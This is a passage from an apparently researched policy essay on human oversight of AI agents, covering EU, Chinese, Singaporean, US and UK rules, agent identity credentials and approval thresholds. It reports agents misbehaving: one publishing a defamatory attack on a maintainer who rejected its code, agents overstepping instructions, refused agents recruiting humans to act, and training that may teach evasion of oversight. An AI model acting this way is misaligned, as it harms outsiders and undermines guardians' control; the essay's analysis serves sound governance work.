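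- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The clinic's recruitment agent would belong to the earlier group. The Act also exempts systems already on the market by a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

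The exemption will be hard to apply to agents, because software companies often replace the underlying model and an agent's behaviour can change even when nobody redesigns it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* identifies a similar difficulty with "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change large enough to require a new check that a system complies. Somebody has to decide when an agent's adaptation goes beyond what the provider anticipated and counts as a modification.

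### Which agents fall outside the high-risk class

The AI Act has no legal category for agents and covers them as AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in recruitment, education and the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that agents are not necessarily high-risk, even though most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems.

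*AI Agents Under EU Law* sorts common kinds of agent by what they do. A recruitment agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk. The following agents usually are not:

- a customer-service agent that answers questions and processes refunds;
- a coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software;
- a finance agent that checks invoices and triggers payments;
- a sales agent that writes to potential customers;
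- a research agent that searches databases and writes reports.

Some of them would become high-risk in a different role. A finance agent would be high-risk if it assessed people's creditworthiness, and so would a customer-service agent if it took part in decisions about credit or insurance.

The clinic's purchasing agent is much like the finance agent. It can pay the wrong supplier and empty the clinic's account without being classed as high-risk, whereas an agent that only ranks CVs is high-risk even if it cannot spend money. The classification makes sense for protecting people's safety and fundamental rights, but it's a poor guide to how closely a guardian needs to watch an agent. Other law still applies to agents that aren't high-risk, including the EU's data protection regulation and the AI Act's own transparency rules, which include a requirement that providers make sure people know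 when they are dealing with an AI system.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could greatly expand the high-risk class if regulators follow them. Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. Companies commonly sell agents as general assistants, so many products that seem to fall outside the class could fall inside it. The clinic's agent could have been high-risk even before it read a CV.

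The guidelines would not be binding even in final form, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and consulted on it until 23 June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. If the final version keeps this rule, providers can either build the oversight that Article 14 requires or, at much lower cost, state clearly in all their material that nobody should use the agent for recruitment, credit or the other listed purposes.

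It would also transfer the risk to the guardian. The draft notes that, under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can become subject to the provider's obligations. If the software company had clearly ruled out recruitment and the manager used the agent for it anyway, the clinic might have to meet Article 14 itself, for a system it did not build and probably cannot redesign.

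She could not avoid this by approving every rejection personally. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. The Act has a narrow exception for systems that perform only minor procedural or preparatory tasks. An agent that only schedules interviews might qualify, but one that ranks candidates would probably be profiling them, which the Act excludes from the exception.

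### Does Article 14 suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents undermine the Act's assumptions. The Act treats a system as having clear limits and risks that stay fairly stable after release, and it divides duties among parties with distinct roles. They find its approach to oversight "ill-suited to autonomous systems that are intended to operate largely independently of humans". They object that Article 14 assumes an overseer can interpret a system's behaviour in real time and undo it.

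In an Anthropic experiment, Claude ran a small office vending machine. It found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the business lost money. A later version performed much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

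Gardhouse and colleagues stress that Claude's failures in the original experiment went beyond a single wrong output. But the example fits their argument awkwardly. A vending machine is not a high-risk use, so the main problem with Article 14 in this case is that it would not have applied.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* accepts that agents strain the Act but expects agents to be changed to meet its essential requirements, which are fixed. Any technical standard for Article 14 must therefore address the gap in oversight that opens when a system takes many steps on its own. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements". On this reading, Article 14 keeps such an agent off the market until people can oversee it, rather than wrongly assuming that they already can.

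The wording of Article 14 supports this reading when it comes to undoing actions. An overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and these are alternatives. The manager cannot unsend a rejection letter, but she can override the decision if the agent holds the letter until she has seen it. For irreversible actions, the provider would have to make the agent wait for a human decision before acting, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* also recommends. This is possible, though it makes the agent slower and less convenient.

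The objection is stronger on reading behaviour. Article 14 requires an overseer to be able to monitor the system "duly", but does not require a person to watch every step as it happens. Alerts, samples and logs could be enough, though a stop button works only if somebody realises in time that they should press it. As with the declined meetings that Baum and colleagues describe, thirty rejections could each be defensible and together still turn away nearly everyone over fifty. Article 14 would require the provider to help the manager notice such a pattern, but does not specify how either of them should do so. It also sets no limit on how many decisions or agents one person may oversee.

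*AI Agents Under EU Law* also warns that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, could teach an agent to evade oversight. The manager would then be monitoring behaviour that training had shaped to look acceptable.

Information is another weak point. The model developer, the software company that built the agent and the clinic may be three different organisations, and the Act regulates the model separately from the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what these parties know. The manager's competence under Article 26 depends on instructions from the software company, which may know little about how the model was trained. Better disclosure by the software company would help, but only within the limits of its own knowledge.

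Official guidance might eventually answer some of these questions. In early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published nothing specifically about agents, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, and the draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight had not gone out for public comment. The Future Society, a think tank where Gardhouse and Oueslati both work, predicted that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 discuss agentic systems, but they concern which systems are high-risk, and the Commission has postponed guidance on how to comply.

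Providers can comply with Article 14 when an agent performs a limited task and pauses before it does anything irreversible. Nobody has yet shown how they could comply when an agent runs for days, starts sub-agents and sends hundreds of messages. Gardhouse and colleagues are right about this second kind of agent, but it does not follow that the law, rather than the agents, should change.

### China's three tiers of decisions

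China, unlike the EU, has an official document written specifically for agents. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full translation. Its sixth item calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

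- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that the agent may make if the user authorises them;
- decisions that the agent may make autonomously.

Users must be able to know what the agent does autonomously and must keep "ultimate decision-making authority" over it. Agents must not exceed what users have authorised. The Opinions do not assign particular actions to the tiers. At the clinic, the manager might reserve any change to a supplier's bank details for herself, authorise the agent to make routine payments up to a limit, and let it compare prices on its own.

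The user keeps final authority even over decisions the agent makes autonomously. But the Opinions do not specify when the user must learn of an action. If the agent orders syringes on Tuesday and the manager finds out on Friday, she can use her authority only if the order can still be cancelled. Article 14 raises the same difficulty with irreversible actions, and the Opinions provide no stop button or other specific mechanism to deal with it. They do call for tools that can detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour.

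Accounts differ on the document's legal force and date. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it "implementation guidelines", while Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as "high-level opinions". The lawyer Sarah Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, counts it among three regulatory developments that China introduced in July 2026.

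The text of the Opinions supports Xinhua and Trivium. It has no start date and no penalties, and it reads like a work plan, with instructions to study, explore and encourage. The item on decision authority is an instruction to officials to define the boundaries, which suggests that they had not yet done so. In an official Q&A, translated in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration presents the Opinions as a measure for carrying out the government's existing "AI+" policy. The Opinions therefore date from 8 May and do not by themselves bind a company or a user. The July date may come from China's separate rules on human-like chatbots, which Zhao discusses alongside the Opinions.

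The Opinions still indicate where binding rules are likely to appear. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and can impose filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk activities such as office work, the Opinions rely mostly on self-assessment, reporting and rules set by platforms and industry. The clinic's agent could belong to either group because it does office work in healthcare, where the Opinions support mandatory standards.

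The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then issued a first set of firm requirements on 6 November 2026, in a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with pre-installed agents. Zhou (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, reports that the notice covers permissions, users' rights and the way agents carry out tasks, among other matters. Before companies offer users an update for devices already in use, they must also have experts assess it. According to National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), the devices must pass checks on their agents as part of network access testing, and manufacturers must report major changes to the ministry and test again.

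These duties fall on manufacturers, and the phone's owner has none. The Opinions likewise treat the user mainly as someone with rights to protect. They give users a right to know but no duty to find out, so a clinic manager in China who never checked what her agent was doing would not be breaching them.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) contrasts its "bottom-up" approach with China's "top-down" one. The framework advises organisations that deploy agents to do four things:

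- assess the risks beforehand, choose suitable tasks, and limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data;
- make humans meaningfully accountable, with checkpoints at which the agent must wait for approval;
- apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, including tests before release and monitoring afterwards;
- give the people who use the agent enough information and training to use it responsibly.

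The framework is closer to a guardian's daily work than the AI Act is. It applies to agents in any sector, so the clinic manager could use it for both the purchasing agent and the recruitment agent. It also addresses automation bias, which matters because an approval means little if the approver has stopped reading the requests.

A company can ignore the framework without breaking the law. In a negligence case, though, a supplier's lawyer might cite the framework as evidence of what a careful deployer does. A court would not have to agree, but a manager who had followed it would have a better defense than one who had never considered where the agent should stop and ask.

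Human oversight is also a principle of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. In the original 2025 Consensus, AI researchers from several countries agreed on which safety problems most needed work. Such a statement may influence later standards, but it doesn't legally require anyone to oversee an agent.

### Proposals in the United States and Britain

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, which has no legal force, would place duties on users of agents and link agents to identities. The EU AI Act, by contrast, places its duties on providers and deployers and leaves out people who use agents privately. A law that bound users could cover the guardian of a household agent. It could also cover an employee who uses an agent that the employer chose and configured, which would be fair only if the employee could limit or stop the agent.

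Britain's data protection regulator issued a call for evidence on agents in October 2026. This asks people for information before the regulator settles its position, so it creates no new duties for guardians.

British law requires organisations to let people contest certain decisions made by agents and obtain human intervention. This applies when a decision uses someone's personal data, has a legal or similarly significant effect on them, and is made without meaningful human involvement. A nurse whom the clinic's agent turned down could ask for a human to look at her application. The clinic would need somebody who understood the decision well enough to review it and had the authority to change it.

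## How can an agent be traced to its guardian?

The February 2026 incident that Yao analyses began when an AI agent named MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to the attack. Shambaugh had only the name of an account, whereas the vaccine supplier in the defamation example knew which clinic to sue.

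### What the victim could find out

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh's blog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes the operator, who described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents, inside a virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The agent's personality was defined in a plain English text file that the agent could edit and that included the line "Don't stand down".

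The operator barely supervised the agent. They had told it to blog about its work so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages, and when it mentioned a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They deny ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. Once complaints arrived, they told the agent to "act more professional", but they left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. Unlike the receptionist in the hiring example, who was named as responsible for an agent he had no power to stop, this operator could stop the agent and soon had the information to do so, but nobody knew who they were.

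GitHub, the site where programmers share code, publicly shows when an account is active. Shambaugh found that this account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. The regular activity suggests software rather than a person typing, but it does not show what instructions the software had. He estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an agent.

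He could not find out who the operator was. Before anyone came forward, he had asked the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove control of the agent without revealing a name. He later found a few clues to the operator's location and background but did not share them because he thought a witch hunt would not be productive.

It is hard to say how many agents act without disclosing what they are, partly because some people pretend to be agents. A Tsinghua University study that Shambaugh cites estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents. According to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that 23 percent of Americans had bought something using AI within a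 30-day period. That figure doesn't show how many sellers knew they were dealing with an agent.

### From an action back to a person

Suppose the clinic's agent sends an order to a new supplier, who wants to know whether the order is genuine and whom to call if it isn't.

An agent needs an identifier to be traced to its guardian. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for every "instance" of a system, which is roughly one running session with one user. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular plane and leads to its maintenance history. Today's access tokens usually identify a user or device to a single service, so they cannot show that the same agent disrupted two different websites. The identifier also needs a cryptographic signature and a secure tie to the agent's output, or a fraudster could attach one agent's identifier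 to a different agent.

Somebody must then link that identifier to a person or company whose identity they have checked. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this "identity binding" and compares it to a car's licence plate. An agent can also be linked to people other than its user, such as a manager who reviews its actions. This matters because the person who pays for the subscription may not be the one who oversees the agent.

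The supplier also needs a delegation credential, a signed digital statement of what the agent may do, because a name does not prove that the manager allowed this particular order. The clinic's credential might cover orders of up to 500 euros from listed suppliers until 31 March. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) requires that an outsider be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that the agent has permission for what it is doing. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), the user should also know how long the access lasts, which data it exposes and which actions need separate confirmation.

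Payment companies have already built parts of a system for tracing agents to their guardians. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user authorises a transaction through a signed mandate that is cryptographically tied to its contents, and the system returns a receipt. Visa has a protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. A mandate could expose a payment that the manager never authorised, but it wouldn't help with a defamatory email, because people don't sign mandates for emails.

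The manager must also be able to withdraw the credential. *Delegation Rights* calls for revocation to cancel active credentials and stop actions already in the queue, while leaving the underlying account open. This is difficult because an order may be halfway through the supplier's system when she revokes the credential. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) takes its title from this problem. The specifications it cites for agent certificates and for revoking access across many services at once were still drafts in 2026.

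A log of the agent's activity completes the chain from agent to guardian. In the Matplotlib case, a trustworthy log would have settled a question for which Shambaugh could only give odds. It also matters who can erase the log. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from Senator Mark Warner's office, would require consumer agents to keep real-time records for their users, but it exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete. This exemption protects the user's privacy, but it would also let an operator like MJ Rathbun's destroy the evidence.

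In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. The parts look feasible, and some are in use for payments. Getting thousands of unrelated services to recognise the same identifiers is a bigger obstacle than the cryptography.

### Where the chain breaks

A sub-agent may have its own identifier but no link to the agent that started it. In a scenario from Chan, Kolt and colleagues, a user's agent makes scam calls through several sub-agents, which may run at different companies. If each sub-agent's identifier links to its parent agent's, the police can trace one recorded call back to the user. But the user could prevent this by choosing companies that don't issue identifiers, or by copying one session's contents into a new session by hand. Chan, Kolt and colleagues concede that the police might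 find the user anyway through internet addresses, so in this case identifiers might only save time.

Withdrawing a parent agent's permission should also stop its sub-agents. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which the parent must prove at regular intervals that it is still live. When the proofs stop, the sub-agents lose their authority after a delay called the "zombie window", which has a fixed maximum if clocks and keys work as intended. Under VERA, a system covered in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a shared sub-agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. This avoids disrupting other users, but a sub-agent that a guardian thinks she has shut down may still be working for somebody else.

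An agent can also change while its identifier stays the same. MJ Rathbun's operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" was added to its personality file, and the agent may have added it itself. A credential issued at the start would have stayed valid after this change, even if the guardian had not noticed it.

When an agent runs on its guardian's own machine, no hosting company issues its identifier or keeps its log. Chan, Kolt and colleagues leave this problem largely open. They suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automates security certificates for websites. That would help guardians who want to identify themselves, but someone who prefers anonymity, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, has no reason to sign up unless another service requires it.

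The most practical place to check is therefore the service the agent wants to use, such as a bank, a telephone company or a code-sharing site. Even this fails if the service can't tell the agent from a human, for example because the agent is using the clinic manager's browser and password. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the AI AGENT Act does not address agents that control a user's browser and deal with a platform "as" the user.

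### Who should hold the guardian's name?

Even a complete chain does not settle who may follow it to the end. There are three broad options.

| Arrangement | What an injured outsider learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | The guardian's name, immediately | Exposes every guardian, including those whose agents harm nobody |
| Record held by a platform or other intermediary | The name, after a lawful request | Slow and perhaps expensive; the record can leak |
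| No identification | Whatever the guardian chooses to reveal | Often no way to obtain redress |

The case for anonymity is serious. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that identifying guardians could expose them to "doxxing", the hostile publication of personal details, and could deter whistleblowers and people with unusual ideas. According to Chan, Kolt and colleagues, identifiers could also be used to track users across websites, much as cookies are, and overreaching governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an agent. An attacker who copies an identifier could direct suspicion at an innocent person. People who object to being identified may have to accept it if the services they need stop dealing with unidentified agents.

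Most of these objections apply more to a public register than to a confidential record. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary hold the name and release it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Unless the name is released, a website might learn only that a real person is responsible. But confidentiality doesn't prevent leaks or government overreach, so Chan, Kolt and colleagues would require identifiers mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. They would let services slow down unidentified agents without blocking them, and they caution against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence.

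The AI AGENT Act is closer to the confidential model than press coverage suggests. CyberScoop reported that the draft would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, but the June text has no explicit rule to that effect. It would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and would make an agent's request for access "verifiable". A federal standards body would also have to find or write standards for checking an agent's identity and registration. Senator Mark Warner's office says the aim is to show websites that an agent has valid authorisation (*Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*, 2026). A large platform could confirm that a user had authorised the agent, but the draft gives someone in Shambaugh's position no right to the user's name.

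The draft covers people who run their own agents, because it counts them as providers. MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to register if GitHub qualified as a large platform, one with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. However, the Commission could let providers register by self-attestation, and platforms could refuse unregistered agents but would not have to. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it went to a Senate committee.

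A confidential record is the best of the three options for most agents. The clinic already trades under a public name and loses little by attaching it to its orders, but someone whose agent books the family holiday has no reason to appear in a public register. The weakness of a confidential record is that opening it takes a court order, which a volunteer with one defamatory post against him may not think worth the trouble. The platform could make this easier by passing his complaint to the guardian, or to the company running the agent, and suspending the agent if nobody answered. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down, and with such a system he could have asked on the first day.

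### When the guardian leaves, dies or stops responding

A record that leads to a former employee is of little use. The simplest safeguard is to make permissions expire. Heartbeat credentials do this for a parent agent and its sub-agents, and the same could be done with humans. The clinic manager might have to confirm every month that she is still in charge. If she didn't, the agent would lose its access, so a forgotten agent would stop by default. The confirmation should require her to look at something, such as a summary of the month's orders, or she may click it without thinking.

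An organisation can also tie the agent's authority to the guardian's. *Provable Authority* proposes checking an agent's authority each time it acts, using the same record that governs what human delegates may do. If the clinic removed the manager from that record on her last day, an agent whose authority depended on hers could not make its next payment, even if no colleague or heir remembered that it existed.

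Expiry can itself do harm. If the manager falls ill and the agent stops ordering vaccines, patients may miss their doses. The clinic should name a successor who is warned before the permission runs out and already has the access needed to take over. Microsoft allows a group to sponsor an agent, so the agent still has a sponsor if one person leaves. But each member may assume that someone else is dealing with the warning, so one of them should be responsible for responding by a set date. If nobody responds, the agent should first lose the ability to place new orders and send messages, while deliveries already under way continue and the log stays intact.

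These measures work only if the agent depends on services that check its permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes designs in which an intermediary holds the passwords and keys, and the agent never has them. The clinic could then cut off its agent at the intermediary even if nobody could reach the machine running the agent. This control would not work on an agent with its own funds and keys, like the one Leibo and colleagues imagine, which pays for its own servers.

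Leibo and colleagues would give such an agent a stable address, either through registration with a trusted authority or through cryptography. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours cryptographic identifiers in decentralised systems because they are unique without relying on a central provider. Such an address could outlast the company that built the agent, but it would identify only the agent, not anyone who answers for it. A hosting company could do more by checking once a year that a living person or an active business still rents the server. An ownerless agent would fail this check even if it could pay the bill.

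## Which actions should be put to the guardian, and in what form?

Even a guardian whom everyone can find needs to be told about the right actions at the right time. The clinic's agent may take hundreds of actions a week, most of them routine, such as reading the stock list. Answering questions about every one would be more work for the manager than doing the purchasing herself, but if the agent never asked, she would learn about a bad payment only from the bank statement, after the money had been sent.

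*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent products it examined in April 2026 let users approve individual actions while the agent runs. It also concludes that no existing method combines strong protection with little effort for the user. Approving each action gives strong protection, but a single instruction to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval requests.

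### From a log entry to a refusal

The software that controls an agent can respond to a proposed action in five ways:

- let the agent proceed, and log the action;
- let it proceed, and include the action in a periodic summary;
- let it proceed, and notify the guardian at once;
- make it wait for her approval;
- refuse, whatever she would have answered.

China's Opinions divide decisions by who may make them, whereas these responses differ mainly in when the guardian finds out. A log can contain the same facts as a summary, but nobody has to open it. Shavit and colleagues still recommend giving users a ledger of everything the agent did, because it covers far more actions than approval requests could and barely slows the agent.

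Refusal suits actions that are almost never worth the risk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes auto mode, in which software checks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. The software blocks some actions outright, called "hard denies", such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

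An agent that is refused an action may look for another way to get it done. Shavit and colleagues warn that it might email a person and persuade them to do it. For example, an agent that cannot pay a supplier could ask the clinic's bookkeeper to make the transfer. Repeated refusals are therefore a reason to involve the guardian. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

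### What makes an action significant

The obvious test for whether to put an action to the guardian is how much harm it could do. Anthropic graded harmful actions by its coding agent from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. In its guidance for Claude models, Anthropic also gives weight to how many people an action affects and how vulnerable they are, so a late delivery of vaccines would count for more than one of printer paper.

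Anthropic's scale combines the size of a harm with whether anyone can reverse it. A guardian should consider these separately because they call for different responses. If she can reverse a large mistake until tomorrow evening, the agent only needs to tell her promptly, but it should ask her before risking a smaller mistake that nobody can reverse.

An action's effects on outsiders are a separate reason to put it to the guardian, because outsiders never agreed to the risk. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish the person who delegates a task from the people it affects, who need their own ways to learn of an action, contest it and obtain a remedy. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, propose concentrating human attention before consequential or hard-to-reverse changes, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects anyone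 besides the person who delegated it.

European law supports the same approach. *AI Agents Under EU Law* finds that an agent's legal duties depend on its external effects, not its internal design, and advises companies to start by listing everything their agent does to the outside world. It also reports the "rule of 2", a rule of thumb from Spain's data protection authority. Without human oversight, an agent should not do all three of these things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and act autonomously in ways that affect individuals. Otherwise, a stranger could hide instructions in a message and get the agent to leak the data. The clinic's agent reads emails from anyone who claims to be a supplier. If it can also open patient records and send messages by itself, it breaks the rule, even though each ability seems reasonable alone.

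Another test is how far the action strays from what the guardian asked for. In one case that Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to somebody else. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent sought a role with full control of the account. Both agents were still trying to do their task, but they filled gaps in their instructions with guesses. An agent should ask its guardian before deleting something that it is only guessing belongs to the user.

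Finally, small actions can add up. If the clinic requires approval only for payments above $500, an agent can spend $20,000 in forty payments without asking. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested a running total as a remedy. Their software required a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, even if the user had already given standing permission. Splitting a payment succeeded every time without the running total and never with it. But a running total covers only what someone has thought to count. It would not have caught the pattern of declined student meetings that Baum and colleagues describe, because no money was involved and nobody was counting refusals by type of correspondent.

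These tests give the following results for six actions of the clinic's agent.

| Proposed action | What matters most | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder $90 of gloves from a listed supplier | Small, returnable and exactly what the manager asked for | Proceed and log |
| Switch to a cheaper brand of syringe | Returnable, but the nurses have to use them | Weekly summary |
| Cancel the standing vaccine order after two late deliveries | Serious, but the supplier will reinstate it until 5 p.m. the next day | Notify at once |
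| Pay a $20,000 invoice into an account the supplier has just changed | Large, hard to recover and a familiar pattern of fraud | Wait for approval |
| Tell neighbouring clinics about problems with a supplier's stock | Irreversible, harms an outsider and goes well beyond ordering supplies | Wait for approval |
| Send a supplier the names of patients waiting for a vaccine | Irreversible, exposes patients and is unnecessary for the order | Refuse |

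The vaccine cancellation is the least certain of the six. Notifying the manager is enough only if she reads her messages that day and the supplier keeps its promise to reinstate the order. If either is doubtful, the agent should ask first. The glove order should move up the table if the agent places it eleven times in a week.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose p is the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, c the chance that the guardian would catch the problem when asked, and k the cost of interrupting her. Asking is worthwhile when

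**p × L × c > k**

The left side is the average loss that asking prevents. A $20,000 payment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $20. Asking a manager whose time is worth $60 an hour costs $3 if it takes her three minutes. If she would catch half of all bad payments, asking saves $10 on average, so it is worth the cost. If she would catch only 13.6 percent, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers caught in an experiment by Anthropic, it saves only $2.72. She would have to catch 15 percent for asking to break even.

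The $90 glove order has the same chance of error, so its expected loss is nine cents. Reviewing it for three minutes would not be worthwhile even if the guardian caught every error.

Despite the $2.72 result, a better check may be worth paying for, because the expected loss from an unchecked payment is still $20. If the manager phoned the supplier on a number she already had, the call might cost $10 of her time and catch 95 percent of bad payments. It would save $19, for a net gain of $9, compared with $7 for the attentive click and a small loss for the inattentive one.

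The result also depends heavily on p, the chance of a bad payment, which nobody knows precisely. If a supplier's new bank account raises p to one in a hundred, asking saves $27.20 even when the manager catches only 13.6 percent of bad payments. The clinic could therefore reasonably let routine $20,000 payments go to a familiar account without asking, and still ask when the account has changed. The agent's own estimate of p is a poor guide, since an agent fooled by a fraudster will report that all is well.

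The rule also omits several costs and benefits, the most important being the cost of wrong refusals. If the manager turns down one harmless payment in fifty, and each mistake costs $200 in late fees and apologies, each request costs about $4 more on average. The attentive manager's gain then falls from $7 to $3.

Requests also affect one another, which the rule doesn't account for. A question that seems worth $3 may use up attention the guardian needs for the next one, lowering c for a much larger payment. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this with an approver who became more likely to say yes with every prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62 percent of sessions when the software never asked, 35 percent when it asked about everything, and 31 percent when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The ranking of these policies depended on the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation supports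 selective asking only if real people tire at a rate close to the one assumed.

The loss L should include losses to other people. A false message to neighbouring clinics costs the manager nothing until somebody sues, so a clinic that counted only its own money would let the agent send it. Some harms, such as a child's missed vaccination, are hard to price. Approval can also have value even when the approver catches few mistakes. Shavit and colleagues note that a human in the loop may also serve to assign liability or preserve human dignity. These are reasons to have a person review a rejected job applicant's case, but weak reasons to interrupt anyone about gloves.

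### Notification works only while the act can still be undone

When the agent acts first and notifies the guardian afterwards, she can prevent only the share of the loss, u, that is still preventable when she reads the message. The notification is then worth p × L × c × u. Suppose the agent cancels the vaccine order at noon and the supplier will reinstate it until 5 p.m. the next day. If the manager reads the message at two, u is close to 1. If she reads it two days later, u may be zero, in which case the notification can't help with that order however alert she is. It can still help her prevent a repetition or warn the people affected.

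Shavit and colleagues hold that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". They examined 63 public documents on agents, including research papers, technical documentation and governance frameworks. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, 6 clearly showed where checkpoints were placed, and 2 clearly showed means of recovery. The researchers chose documents rich in technical detail, and companies may have controls that they do not describe. Even so, a customer reading such documents could learn how an agent keeps records much more easily than how anyone could stop or repair its actions.

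Software can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. The clinic could keep the agent's unusual emails in the outbox for two hours and notify the manager straight away, so that she can stop them. This interrupts her less than an approval request because she doesn't have to answer. But her silence counts as consent, so an email still goes out if she spends those two hours with patients. Delay is a reasonable compromise for a complaint to a supplier, but not for an accusation sent to the supplier's customers.

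### Writing the terms down beforehand

Somebody has to turn these tests into instructions for a particular agent. One way is to write the "normative agenda" that Baum and colleagues propose, which sets out the agent's purposes, boundaries and values, and the triggers for asking a human. These triggers can include high uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes, or signs that the agent's conduct is drifting over many actions.

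The guardian doesn't have to write all this from scratch, because much of it follows from her job. The research-group leader in their correspondence example is a supervisor, a colleague and a member of an institution with confidentiality rules, and each role brings obligations that she can put in the agenda. These roles can conflict, as when a student urgently needs an hour on the day a funder expects a report. In the agenda, she should settle the conflicts she can foresee and tell the agent to ask her about the rest.

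Most entries in the agenda will be defaults with exceptions. For example, the leader may let the agent decline unsolicited media requests, but this permission should not cover a request from a journalist who is an old collaborator. Baum and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every exception in advance. They want the agenda to state the reasons behind its rules so that an agent can recognise unlisted exceptions.

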